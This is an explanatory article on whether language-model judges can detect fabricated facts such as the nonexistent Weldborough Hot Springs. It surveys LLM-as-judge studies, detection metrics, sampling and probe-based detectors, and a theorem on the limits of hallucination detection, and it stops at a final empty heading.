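# Can a strong language model judge detect invented facts, such as places and parks that do not exist?

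## What it means to detect an invented place in a long text

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what plausibly comes next. Plausible text can be false, and researchers call the false statements a model produces hallucinations. A fabrication is a hallucination that presents an invented detail as fact, such as a park that does not exist. A travel guide or long report can contain hundreds of details, more than most publishers will check by hand, so many now use a second language model to look for the first one's mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether the second model can find a fabricated place and what it needs to do so.

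In July 2025, the website of Tasmania Tours, a small tour company, posted an AI-written list of Tasmania's seven best hot spring experiences for 2026 that included an invented place, Weldborough Hot Springs. Weldborough is a real village in the northeast, a former tin-mining settlement, but it has never had hot springs, according to *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026). Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel there, told CNN that calls about the springs began in September and grew to about five a day, with two or three people turning up at the hotel to look for them (Ralphs, 2026, *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*). The tour company's owner said that a contractor had produced the article with AI, and that he normally reviews each post but was out of the country when this one appeared.

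Something similar happened in Peru in 2025, according to a BBC report retold by ZME Science. Two tourists paid nearly $160 to reach a rural road, where they planned to start a hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". A guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, stopped them. He said that the canyon does not exist and that its name combines two places unrelated to the description.

### Three errors about a place

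Weldborough Hot Springs is an invented place. A text can also put a real place in the wrong location. Tasmania has thermal springs at Hastings, in the south, and an article that put them in the northeast would be wrong only about their location. The trip-planning app Layla made this kind of error when it told users about an Eiffel Tower in Beijing. Or a text can locate a real place correctly but give it a false attribute. An article that recommended bathing in the warm waters of the Weld River would do this. The river runs near Weldborough, but Probert called it "freezing" and said the prospectors who search it for sapphire and tin wear wetsuits.

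These errors call for different checks. A gazetteer, a reference list of place names with their types and locations, has an entry for the Weld River but doesn't give its temperature. It would expose the misplaced springs only if someone compared locations as well as names. A judge that only checks whether each named place exists can catch the invented name but will miss the wrong temperature and the misplaced springs.

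The line between an invented place and a false claim about a real one is not always clear. "Weldborough Hot Springs" is an invented name, but the same mistake written as "Weldborough has hot springs" is a false claim about a real village. A checker may look up either one, depending on how it splits the text into claims, and a judge that recognises the village may accept the springs for that reason.

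An invented name is hard to catch partly because it follows local naming habits. The invented Weldborough Hot Springs combines a place name with a natural feature, as does the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs. This is roughly what one would expect from a program that writes what sounds plausible. According to Futurism, Gongora Meza explained that such a program "combines pictures and names to create a fantasy".

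The invented name also contradicts nothing else in the text, because the new place comes with its own description and no other sentence depends on it. A wrong distance, by contrast, may conflict with another distance two paragraphs later. The Tasmanian post promised "a peaceful escape", and The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI* adds that it mentioned "therapeutic minerals" and came with AI-generated images. All of these details would fit a real spring, and a reader who checked the images would have found apparent confirmation.

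An invented place is also harder to detect when it is listed among real ones. The list also recommended Hastings, which does have a thermal pool. The Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service's *Cave tours in Newdegate Cave, Hastings Caves State Reserve* tells visitors they need no booking for it. Anyone who spot-checked that entry would have been reassured. Judging entries by how odd they looked would have worked even worse, because the strangest one in the article was probably Liaweenee, a real place with a reputation as the coldest in Australia and a record low of −14.2°C.

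We Are Explorers reported Probert's complaint that the website put hot springs in several Tasmanian locations. The list of seven was perhaps the one clue, because it might have made someone who knew the island suspicious. But that takes background knowledge, which a reader can't get from reading the text closely.

### The model as judge

A judge here is a language model that reads a text and reports whether it contains errors and where. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made what they described as the first systematic study of using language models as judges, although they and others had already tried the idea. Human ratings of chatbot answers are slow and expensive to collect, so they tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could stand in for the raters. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, gathered about 3,000 expert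 votes on the answers, and ran a public website where users compared two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with the human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) traces the practice to this study and to G-Eval, another 2023 study, in which GPT-4 graded texts against written criteria with no reference text to compare them with.

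The 80% figure measures agreement with human preferences, which may not reflect factual accuracy. For example, one of the 80 questions asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii with must-see attractions. A person who votes for the livelier of two posts may not have checked that the attractions exist. A judge that reproduces those votes could therefore prefer a post that includes an invented beach.

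Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it two competing answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and including a reference solution in the prompt cut it to 3. At least one of the problems was elementary, and GPT-4 could solve it when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. So a judge can have the relevant knowledge and still not apply it to a confident piece of text. The sample is tiny and the model dates from 2023, but the distinction between having knowledge and using it applies to places as well as maths.

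Researchers still adopted model judges quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract data from 14,171 conference papers, then analysed the 3,334 that dealt with the most common text-generation tasks. Model judges appeared in fewer than 1% of these papers before 2023 and in 46% of them in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared their model judge with human ratings. Use grew quickly in medicine too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counts 7 studies in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

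### What the judge has in front of it

Most judge designs fall into three types, based on the evidence the judge has. A closed-book judge has only the text, sometimes with the question that prompted it, and relies on what it learned in training. A judge with the source also has the document that the text should agree with, such as the article behind a summary. A search judge can search the web or a database for evidence before it decides. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, call a judge without the source "blind" and a judge with it "informed".

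According to Kumar and colleagues, general-purpose judges usually receive the user's prompt and the answer, perhaps with a scoring guide or a reference answer. Checks built for summaries, or for systems that retrieve passages before they write, also receive the source document. The Tasmanian article may well have had no source document. If the contractor's program wrote the list from memory, there was no source to give a judge, and the list could only have been checked by a closed-book judge, a search judge or a person.

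*HalluHard* (2026), a test set of 950 conversations on law, research, medicine and coding, uses a search judge. The judge extracts the claims from an answer, plans how to find evidence for them, and fetches the cited sources in full, including PDFs. It then checks separately whether a reference exists and whether its content supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the test came out, hallucinated in roughly 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it.

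Kumar and colleagues give an example of how much a judge's verdict can depend on seeing the source. A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, which is understandable, since the reply was fluent and offered no guess. The same judge flagged the reply at once when it also saw the passages, because one of them gave the cost as $100 to $300 per square foot.

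Whether a text *y* is acceptable, written *a(y, w)*, depends on the world *w* it describes. Suppose the same article *y* appears in two versions of Tasmania, *w* with hot springs at Weldborough and *w′* without them. The correct verdicts, *a(y, w)* and *a(y, w′)*, differ, but a judge that works from *y* alone has to return the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Kumar and colleagues tie this to the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no processing of a signal can recover a distinction the signal does not carry.

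A language model never works from *y* alone. It also draws on what it learned in training, which may include a good deal about Tasmania. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the judge's own knowledge a partial and unreliable second channel. They also report that most of the quantitative predictions they drew from their theory failed. The two-Tasmanias argument is sound, but it shows only that the information must come from outside the article. Most of the disagreement is about how much of that information a strong model already has, which the argument doesn't settle.

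### Counting hits and false alarms

The measures that researchers use are easiest to follow on a short passage. Suppose a guide contains these two sentences:

*From Launceston the road leads to Weldborough and on to St Helens, and walkers stop by the Weld River, at Weldborough Hot Springs or on Sapphire Ridge. Those with more time can add Liaweenee, Cradle Mountain, Marions Lookout and the Hastings Caves.*

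The passage names ten places. Eight are real, and two are invented, Weldborough Hot Springs and Sapphire Ridge, the latter made up for this illustration. In real evaluations, someone has to decide beforehand which details are invented, and people disagree about whether to count a detail that nobody can verify. A judge gives each name a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags everything above 50. It gives Liaweenee 80, Weldborough Hot Springs 70, Marions Lookout 60, Sapphire Ridge 40, and the other six names less than 40. It therefore flags three names, of which only Weldborough Hot Springs is invented.

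| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the fabrications present that the judge flags | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| False positive rate | Share of the true details that the judge wrongly flags | 2 of 8, or 25% |
| Precision | Share of the judge's flags that point at a real fabrication | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone; 0.5 is chance | (0.50 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625 |
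| AUC | Probability that a random fabrication scores above a random true detail; 0.5 is chance | 13 of 16 pairs, or 0.81 |

Balanced accuracy is needed because plain accuracy is misleading when fabrications are rare. This judge labels seven out of ten names correctly, but a judge that never flags anything would label eight correctly while detecting no fabrications. Balanced accuracy scores that second judge at 0.5, which is chance level.

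AUC, which some papers write AUROC, does not depend on a cutoff. It is the share of pairs, each made of one invention and one real name, in which the invention has the higher score. Two inventions and eight real names make 16 pairs. The springs outscore seven real names and the ridge outscores six, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. This is higher than the flags alone would suggest because the cutoff of 50 was badly placed. With a cutoff of 35, the judge would have caught the ridge too, with no further false alarms.

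*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy, a well-known detector that samples several answers to the same question from a model and measures how much they differ in meaning. On answers from GPT-5.4, its AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across seven datasets (0.5 is chance). One reason is that models often repeat the same mistake. On a set of financial summaries, all the sampled answers agreed in meaning in 99% of the cases where the model had hallucinated, so the detector had no disagreement to measure.

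The false positive rate matters far more in a long text than it seems to in a passage of ten names. Take a guidebook with 200 place names, four of them invented, and a judge with the same recall and false positive rate as before. The judge catches two of the four and raises 49 false alarms. Precision drops from 33% to about 4%, and a reader has to look up 51 places to find two errors. With a false positive rate of 1%, the judge would raise about two false alarms, and about half its flags would be right. Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, point out that false alarms use up human reviewers' limited time, so they report how many hallucinations each detector catches when its false positive rate is capped at a fixed level between 1% and 15%.

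Recall in long texts depends on the rule for deciding whether a complaint has identified the error. Kumar and colleagues scored one run of their judge without the source in two ways. Recall was 65% when a small language model decided whether each complaint identified the marked error, and 95% when any overlap between the judge's quotations and the marked words counted. The judge had quoted heavily from the text, and a judge that quotes most of a passage will overlap with almost every error in it, even if it has identified none. A high recall figure for a judge without the source therefore means little without the scoring rule and the false positive rate.

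### Four views

Opinion divides roughly four ways on who or what can detect an invented place like Weldborough Hot Springs. Some researchers hold that a strong model has read enough to recognise many fabrications from memory. Others answer that a judge working only from memory cannot tell a place that does not exist from a real one it never encountered in training. A third view is that the judge has to look things up, and that how well it does depends mainly on what it can find. The fourth is that people must do at least the last part of the checking, because neither a model's memory nor a search can establish whether a remote spring exists.

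## The view that a strong model can judge without outside evidence

The case for a judge that works from memory starts with the idea that checking a name is easier than producing one. A model whose answer announces seven hot springs has to list seven, even if it has information about only one. A judge reading the finished list needs only some sign of whether "Weldborough Hot Springs" is familiar. People, at least, often recognise names they could not have recalled unprompted. If models do too, a model could reject a spring it invented itself when it rereads the list.

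A large model's training text also contains a great deal about well-known places, probably including guidebooks, park websites and travellers' reviews. A popular hot spring would appear in many of these. The Tasmanian article presented its seven entries as the best on the island, so if a judge was trained on plenty of text about Tasmania and a spring appeared in none of it, that is a reason for suspicion. The argument is weaker for more obscure places, but a judge's flags can still be worth reading even if its training text doesn't cover every creek.

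A judge that works from memory also needs less computation, because it reads the article once and runs no searches. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, and that checking each one against outside evidence takes several searches and further calls to a model.

### Cues in the text

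Fabricated text may also read differently from true text. Pawar and colleagues published the full prompt of a closed-book judge that relies partly on this idea. They give GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a question and another model's answer, and tell it to use only its own knowledge and reasoning. The prompt lists five signals of hallucination:

- suspiciously specific details, such as invented names, dates or statistics
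- contradiction of widely known facts
- false confidence about uncertain or obscure topics
- inconsistency within the answer
- confabulation, meaning fabricated information that sounds plausible

The judge returns a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer contains a hallucination, a confidence on the same scale, and its reasoning.

Applying this list by hand to the Weldborough entry shows that it still relies heavily on the judge's memory. The entry didn't contradict itself or any widely known fact, since hardly anyone outside the area knows whether Weldborough has springs. The cue about specific details would miss the entry's vague "therapeutic minerals" but would count against the true record low of −14.2°C at Liawenee. A judge can apply the confabulation cue only after deciding that a detail is fabricated, so that cue can't help detect the invention. The cue about false confidence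 on an obscure topic fits the entry, but it also fits any confident sentence about a small place. The cues would probably work better on a clumsier invention, or on one about a region the judge knows well.

Pawar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in four set-ups to label answers as hallucinated or sound. They used the closed-book set-up for answers with no reference to compare them with, but they report no score for this judge. The thirteen detectors they compared all calculate a score from repeated answers, the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or both. On answers from GPT-5.4, the best of the thirteen reached an AUC between 0.67 and 0.81, depending on the dataset. Nobody can tell from these results whether the closed-book judge would have done better.

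*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested a judge alongside other detectors on 600 answers from four models. The judge gave nearly the same score to every answer, and its hallucination scores were slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. However, the four models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and Cherif ran every language model on a single 16 GB graphics card, which is too small to run a strong judge, so the result is at most evidence against small judges.

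### Asking the writer again

An older method that needs no outside evidence is to give the writing model the same request again and check whether the same details recur. Manakul and colleagues turned this idea into a detector, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. They reasoned that a model will keep producing a fact it has learned, while an invented detail depends more on chance and will differ between attempts.

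To check the Tasmanian list this way, someone would give the contractor's program the original prompt five more times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. They would split each new list into atomic claims, which are short statements that can stand alone, such as "there is a thermal pool at Hastings" and "there are hot springs at Weldborough". They would then count how many of the new lists include each claim. If Hastings appears in all five and Weldborough in none, Weldborough is the entry to doubt.

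Cherif's version turns the count into one score for the whole answer. If two answers contain the sets of claims *A* and *B*, their agreement is the share of all the claims that both contain:

*agree(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

If two answers each list seven springs and three appear in both, there are eleven different springs in total, so the agreement is 3/11, or about 0.27. The hallucination score is 1 minus the average agreement over all pairs of answers.

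Comparing words runs into trouble when two answers say the same thing differently. "Weldborough Hot Springs" and "the thermal pools near Weldborough" are one invention. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore groups the answers by meaning first. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. With *p<sub>k</sub>* as the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

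*H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>*

Suppose we ask the program ten times where to find hot springs in northeast Tasmania. Six answers name Weldborough, two name a second village, and two say there are none. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 0.95. It can range from 0, if all ten answers agree, to 2.30, if all ten have different meanings.

As with the financial summaries, a model can repeat an invention every time. The entropy is 0 whether all ten answers wrongly name Weldborough or correctly name Hastings. Pawar and colleagues found such agreement in at least 39% of the hallucinated cases on every dataset they tried. An invented spring might well recur too, because a village name followed by "Hot Springs" is a likely phrase. In Cherif's tests, the small models' semantic entropy even tended to be lower when they were wrong than when they were right, because they often settled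 on the same common misconception.

Correct answers can also vary. One question in the tests by Pawar and colleagues asks how many people sit on the jury in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Many names in a long text can vary in a similar way. To apply semantic entropy to long text, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each detail, had the model continue it ten times, and measured how much the continuations differed. A sentence that breaks off after "walkers stop by the Weld River, at" has many true endings, so a real place can have entropy as high as an invented one. This is probably one reason the method did worse on long text. With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, its AUC was 0.81 on short trivia answers and 0.71 on long ones.

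The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words can reveal some uncertainty even when it repeats the same answer. Pawar and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which all the sampled answers agreed. On six of their seven datasets, the median uncertainty calculated from these probabilities was higher for hallucinated answers than for sound ones. But 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, had lower uncertainty than the median sound answer.

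Sampling is also limited in practice because it requires access to the model that wrote the text and the prompt it was given, which a tourist reading the company's website did not have. Researchers now use SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy mostly as baselines for newer detectors, some of which examine a model's internal state as it processes text.

### Signs of recognition inside the model

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, investigated whether a model registers internally that a name is familiar. A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Particular patterns in these numbers, which researchers call directions, tend to go with particular meanings. To find them, the team used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden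 state *x* as a sum of a few patterns *d<sub>j</sub>* drawn from a large dictionary:

*x ≈ Σ a<sub>j</sub> d<sub>j</sub> + b*

The weight *a<sub>j</sub>* is zero unless pattern *j* is present, and *b* is a constant.

The researchers tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, a public database. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each pattern, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and subtracted how often it was active on the last token of unknown ones. Some patterns were active almost only on one group. The patterns that best separated known from unknown entities did so for all four types and were in the models' middle layers.

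The known direction responds to San Francisco, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown direction responds to the city of Anthon, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The last two examples are encouraging for detecting invented places, which also combine real parts into a plausible name. The unknown direction was also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

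These directions also affect whether the models answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked 100 questions about unknown entities while changing the strength of each direction. The smaller Gemma model declined to answer nearly every time when they strengthened the unknown direction, and far less often when they removed that direction from its weights. Strengthening the unknown direction could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. The model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the known direction. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

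Part of the mechanism is known. When a model recalls a fact, components called attention heads normally collect what it has stored about the named thing and carry it to the point where the answer begins. The unknown direction suppresses this step, so less of that information reaches the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also reports features that track whether a model knows an entity and influence whether it answers or abstains, according to Obeso and colleagues.

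This is good evidence that models have an internal signal of familiarity and that it affects their behavior. But this signal tracks whether the model can recall facts about a thing. The cities in the dataset came from Wikidata, so the "unknown" ones were real cities that the model could recall few facts about. A high reading on the unknown direction could therefore mean that a spring is invented or only that it is obscure, and critics of this view base their argument on that ambiguity.

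### Reading the signal with a probe

Three of the same researchers went on to build a detector for long texts with Obeso and colleagues. It looks for invented names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes them. For each token *i* it calculates

*p<sub>i</sub> = σ(w · h<sub>i</sub> + b)*

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers call this a linear probe because it only takes a weighted sum before applying σ. The score of a whole detail is the highest score among its tokens. In the phrase "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong, but a high score on them is enough to flag the whole detail. A second version of the probe adds LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra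 weights inserted into the earlier layers and trained for the detection task to make the hidden states more informative.

To train the probes, the team needed long texts with many invented details. They took an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts and wrote a second set about ten times as large, with questions on geography, medicine, law and other fields, and requests for biographies, literature references and accounts of court cases. They told five open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to include as many specific details as possible in their answers, and a search judge labelled the details. They trained the probes for the two Llama models on about 25,000 labelled answers, a mixture of long texts and short replies to trivia questions.

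These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Token entropy, the simplest detector listed, measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

| Detector | AUC, long text | Recall at a 10% false positive rate, long text | AUC, trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
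| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The probes did about as well on medical conversations, though their training data contained none. They also detected wrong answers to maths problems, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88, without being trained on maths.

The trivia results probably overstate how well every detector works, because the team removed borderline cases by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five. Success on trivia also doesn't carry over fully to long text. Linear probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind on long text, however many short examples they learned from.

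A 10% false positive rate is still high for a guidebook. With 200 place names, four of them invented, the probe with adapters would catch about three of the four and raise about 20 false alarms. That is much better than the hypothetical judge that caught two and raised 49, and someone could look up 23 names in an afternoon. Obeso and colleagues still call the probes too unreliable for practical use. In one experiment, they made the 70-billion-parameter model stop and decline to answer whenever the probe scored a token above 0.5. Accuracy on the factual questions it still attempted rose from 28% to 50%, but the share it attempted fell from 76% to 19%, so it lost more than half of its correct answers.

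It is also uncertain how well these scores apply to places. Most of the labelled details were dates, people and organisations, and natural features such as springs and ridges were rare. The probes performed about equally well on every type of detail with at least 200 examples, but this doesn't show how well they work on rarer types. Obeso and colleagues also warn that many errors falsely link real things, so there is no invented name to flag. An article that wrongly placed the Hastings springs in the northeast would make this kind of error.

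### From a model's own text to another's

In most of these tests, each probe monitored text that its own model had written, but a judge usually has to assess someone else's text. Obeso and colleagues therefore ran the probe of each of their five models on text by the other four, and its AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's text. Unlike the sampling methods, a probe does not need the program that wrote the article, so in cases like the Tasmanian one, anyone with an open model and a trained probe could run the text through the model and read off the probe's scores.

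The probes work on text that their own model didn't write, so they can't be detecting only an internal signal that the model was guessing. They may respond to features of the text that any model would detect, to the reading model's own knowledge, or to both. Probes on larger models did better on every kind of text, which is consistent with the idea that knowledge helps and that stronger models are better judges. But the larger models also had more adapter weights to train, which may explain some of the improvement.

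Every probe did worse on text by larger models than on text by smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model may include correct details that a smaller detector lacks the knowledge to confirm. If they are right, a judge's performance depends on how much it knows compared with the model that wrote the text, and better writing models would offset some of the gain from better judges.

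### Asking the model directly

Most people who use a closed-book judge ask it a question and read the reply, without seeing its hidden states. Obeso and colleagues tested this approach too. After a model had written an answer, they quoted one of its sentences back and asked whether it contained a hallucination, yes or no. In half the sentences they chose, all the labelled details were real, and in the other half all were invented. On trivia answers, the two Llama models had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.89. This supports the claim that checking is easier than writing, because the models often identified errors they had just made. On long text, the AUCs fell to between 0.58 and 0.68. The larger model did substantially better than the smaller one.

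Training the models to answer the yes-or-no question, using the same kind of labels the probes had learned from, barely improved their scores. This suggests that the probes did better for some reason besides their thousands of labelled examples. The hidden states seem to hold information that the models' answers leave out. If so, a prompted judge's poor scores don't show that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

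The test may also understate what prompting can do. Both Llama models date from 2024, and they had to answer yes or no without first working through the evidence. The team lists training on written-out reasoning as one thing that might have helped. A newer judge that reasons before it answers could close some of the gap, but this experiment can't show how much.

Many users cannot use the probes. Pawar and colleagues note that companies selling access to their models usually return the text and sometimes the word probabilities, but not the hidden states. A developer could attach a probe to its own model, and anyone can attach one to an open model, but a publisher who pays for a closed model can only prompt it. A probe does not search the web when it checks an article, but its training required labels from a judge that did. Obeso and colleagues counted as invented anything that judge could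 not verify.

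## The view that such a judge cannot tell the unknown from the non-existent

A judge has no stored information about a park whose name was absent from its training data. The park may be real but rarely written about (a "long-tail entity"), or a language model may have made it up. People who doubt closed-book judges argue that the judge cannot tell these two cases apart. It can report that the name is unfamiliar, but this leaves open whether the park exists.

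The "unknown" direction that Ferrando and colleagues found fits this argument, since it responded to both obscure real things and invented ones. It also responded to "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of a famous basketball player's name. A larger model would have seen more of the real names in training, but it would have the same difficulty as the small one in telling whether a name it had not seen was real.

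### How much an unfamiliar name tells the judge

Unfamiliarity can still be evidence that a place is invented. The strength of that evidence depends on the share *q* of names in the text that are invented, the share *c* of real names of that kind that the judge recognises (its coverage), and the chance *f* that it "recognises" an invented name, perhaps because the name resembles a real one.

A share *q*(1 − *f*) of all the names are then invented and unfamiliar to the judge, and a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) are real and unfamiliar. The probability that an unfamiliar name is invented is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

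*P(invented | not recognised) = q(1 − f) / [q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − c)]*

In this example, 100 of 1,000 park names are invented, so *q* is 0.1, and the judge recognises 2% of invented names, so *f* is 0.02. These values and the two levels of coverage in the table are illustrative.

| | Famous parks, *c* = 0.95 | Small municipal parks, *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names the judge doesn't recognise | 98 | 98 |
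| Real names the judge doesn't recognise | 45 | 630 |
| Share of unfamiliar names that are invented | 98 of 143, or 0.69 | 98 of 728, or 0.13 |

With famous parks, the judge can reasonably report that an unfamiliar name is probably invented. It would be wrong about three times in ten, so a publisher should look the park up before deleting it. With small municipal parks, finding a name unfamiliar raises the probability that it was invented only from 10% to 13%. The same report would then be wrong 87% of the time, so the judge should answer that it cannot tell.

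If the judge flagged every unfamiliar name, its recall would be 98% for both famous and municipal parks, but its false positive rate would be 5% for famous parks and 70% for municipal ones. A test that used only famous parks would therefore make the judge look far better than it would be on a guide to municipal parks.

The judge's task is harder when fabrications are rare. In the guidebook with 200 place names and four inventions, *q* is 0.02. Even with 95% coverage, only 29% of the unfamiliar names would be invented, and coverage would have to reach 98% for half of them to be invented. But *q* may be higher for obscure places, because the model that wrote the text also had few real names to draw on. If 40% of the municipal parks were invented, 48% of the unfamiliar names would be. Most of that 48% would reflect the writer's known unreliability, and little would come from the judge's memory.

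The value of *f* also matters. A judge trained on the tour company's article, for instance, may recognise Weldborough Hot Springs. If the judge recognised 30% of invented parks and 30% of real ones, an unfamiliar name would be as likely to be invented as any other.

So when the judge doesn't recognize a place, it needs to estimate how well it knows that kind of place before it can interpret the gap. Researchers can measure this coverage by testing a model on a list of real names, but a judge reading an article has to guess it. The formula also treats recognition as yes-or-no and as the only evidence. A judge that knows some geology might doubt a hot spring it has never heard of because the location is unlikely. The name of a municipal park seldom gives such a clue.

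### A theorem about learning from true statements

The two-Tasmanias argument also applies to a judge with a memory. Suppose nobody had written anything about hot springs at Weldborough, not even that there are none. Everything the judge read in training could then be equally true in both Tasmanias, so its memory and its verdict would be the same in both. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, investigated whether a detector could overcome this problem by reading true statements forever.

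In this framework, a possible world is the set of statements that are true in it. The list of possible worlds may be infinite, and one of them, *K*, is the real world. The set *G* contains every statement the language model can output, and the model hallucinates if any of them is false in *K*.

The detector receives the true statements of *K* one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and each one eventually appears. The detector can also check whether a given statement belongs to a given world on the list, and whether it belongs to *G*. After every step, it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, even if it never determines that it has reached that point.

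Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when some program can work out, from the same stream of true statements, which world is real. E. Mark Gold introduced this second problem in 1967 as language identification in the limit, with languages in place of worlds, and Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when it is solvable. Few lists meet her condition, which requires every world to have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its true statements that are not all true in any smaller world on the list. One world is smaller than another if its true statements are only some of the other's.

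In an example adapted from Gold's reasoning, a river has possible hot springs numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. In world 40, only the first 40 springs exist, in world 41 only the first 41, and so on for every number. In one further world, all of them exist. A language model that lists every spring as real hallucinates in every world except that one.

Suppose an opponent chooses the order of the true statements. He shows the detector spring 1, spring 2 and so on until it guesses that the model is accurate. It must guess this at some point, or it would fail in the world where all the springs exist. If it does so after spring 40, world 40 is still possible. The opponent then repeats spring 40 until the detector changes its guess, which it must do or it would fail in world 40. Then he moves on to spring 41 and repeats the process. Every spring eventually appears, but the detector never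 stops changing its guess, so it fails in the world where all the springs exist.

True statements can rule out a world with too few springs but never one with too many. The same is true of parks, since any list of real parks is consistent with a world that has every real park plus an invented one.

The proof of the theorem turns each kind of program into the other. A program that can identify the real world can detect hallucinations by comparing the model's output with that world. Conversely, we can use a detector to find the real world. We first discard every world that lacks a statement we have seen, which leaves the real world and some that are too large. We then run the detector on each remaining world as though that world were a model's output. The detector eventually reports hallucinations in the ones that are too large, and we choose the first world on the list that passes both tests.

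### What labelled false statements add

However, Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector exists for every list of worlds if it is also given false statements labelled as false. Their detector checks whether the model can output each statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, at least one of its false statements will eventually appear with a label, and the detector's answer will be correct from then on.

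Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied the related problem of identifying the real world from labelled statements drawn at random. They found that identification is possible for every list of worlds, and that the probability of choosing the wrong world can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows.

Karbasi and colleagues present their result as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, and it does show that false examples carry information that true ones lack. But their detector only looks statements up, so it would find Weldborough Hot Springs only after an expert had labelled that exact claim. The proof doesn't show that a finite set of labelled fabrications would teach a judge to recognise new ones. More encouragingly, Obeso and colleagues' probes did carry over to new text after training on labelled details,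 but this is an experimental finding that the theorem neither predicts nor rules out. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled examples a reliable detector needs and whether wrong labels would make it unreliable.

Besides true descriptions, real training text includes corrections, complete lists and sentences with the word "only". A judge that had read the news reports about Weldborough would have seen the equivalent of a labelled false example, and could reject the springs from memory. But most invented parks never make the news, and a denial can appear only after someone has invented the park.

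The theorem also differs from the task of checking a guide in that *G* contains everything a model could ever output, which may be endless, while a publisher has one finite text. For a finite text, true examples are enough in principle, because the detector can flag every statement and remove a flag when the statement turns up among the examples. Eventually only the inventions are still flagged. This detector is the judge that flags whatever it doesn't recognise, and it is right about the whole guide only once its examples cover every real place in it. Until then it also flags real places, and the theorem gives no way to estimate how many.

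Karbasi and colleagues think their simplifications strengthen the negative result. They assume error-free training text, unlimited computing power and statements that are clearly true or false, so the task should be harder for a real detector. They add that the result also holds if the statements arrive at random rather than in an order chosen by an opponent. But in the theorem, failure means that no detector works for every world on the list, and a detector could fail in this sense while rarely making mistakes about actual parks.

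### How judging limits writing

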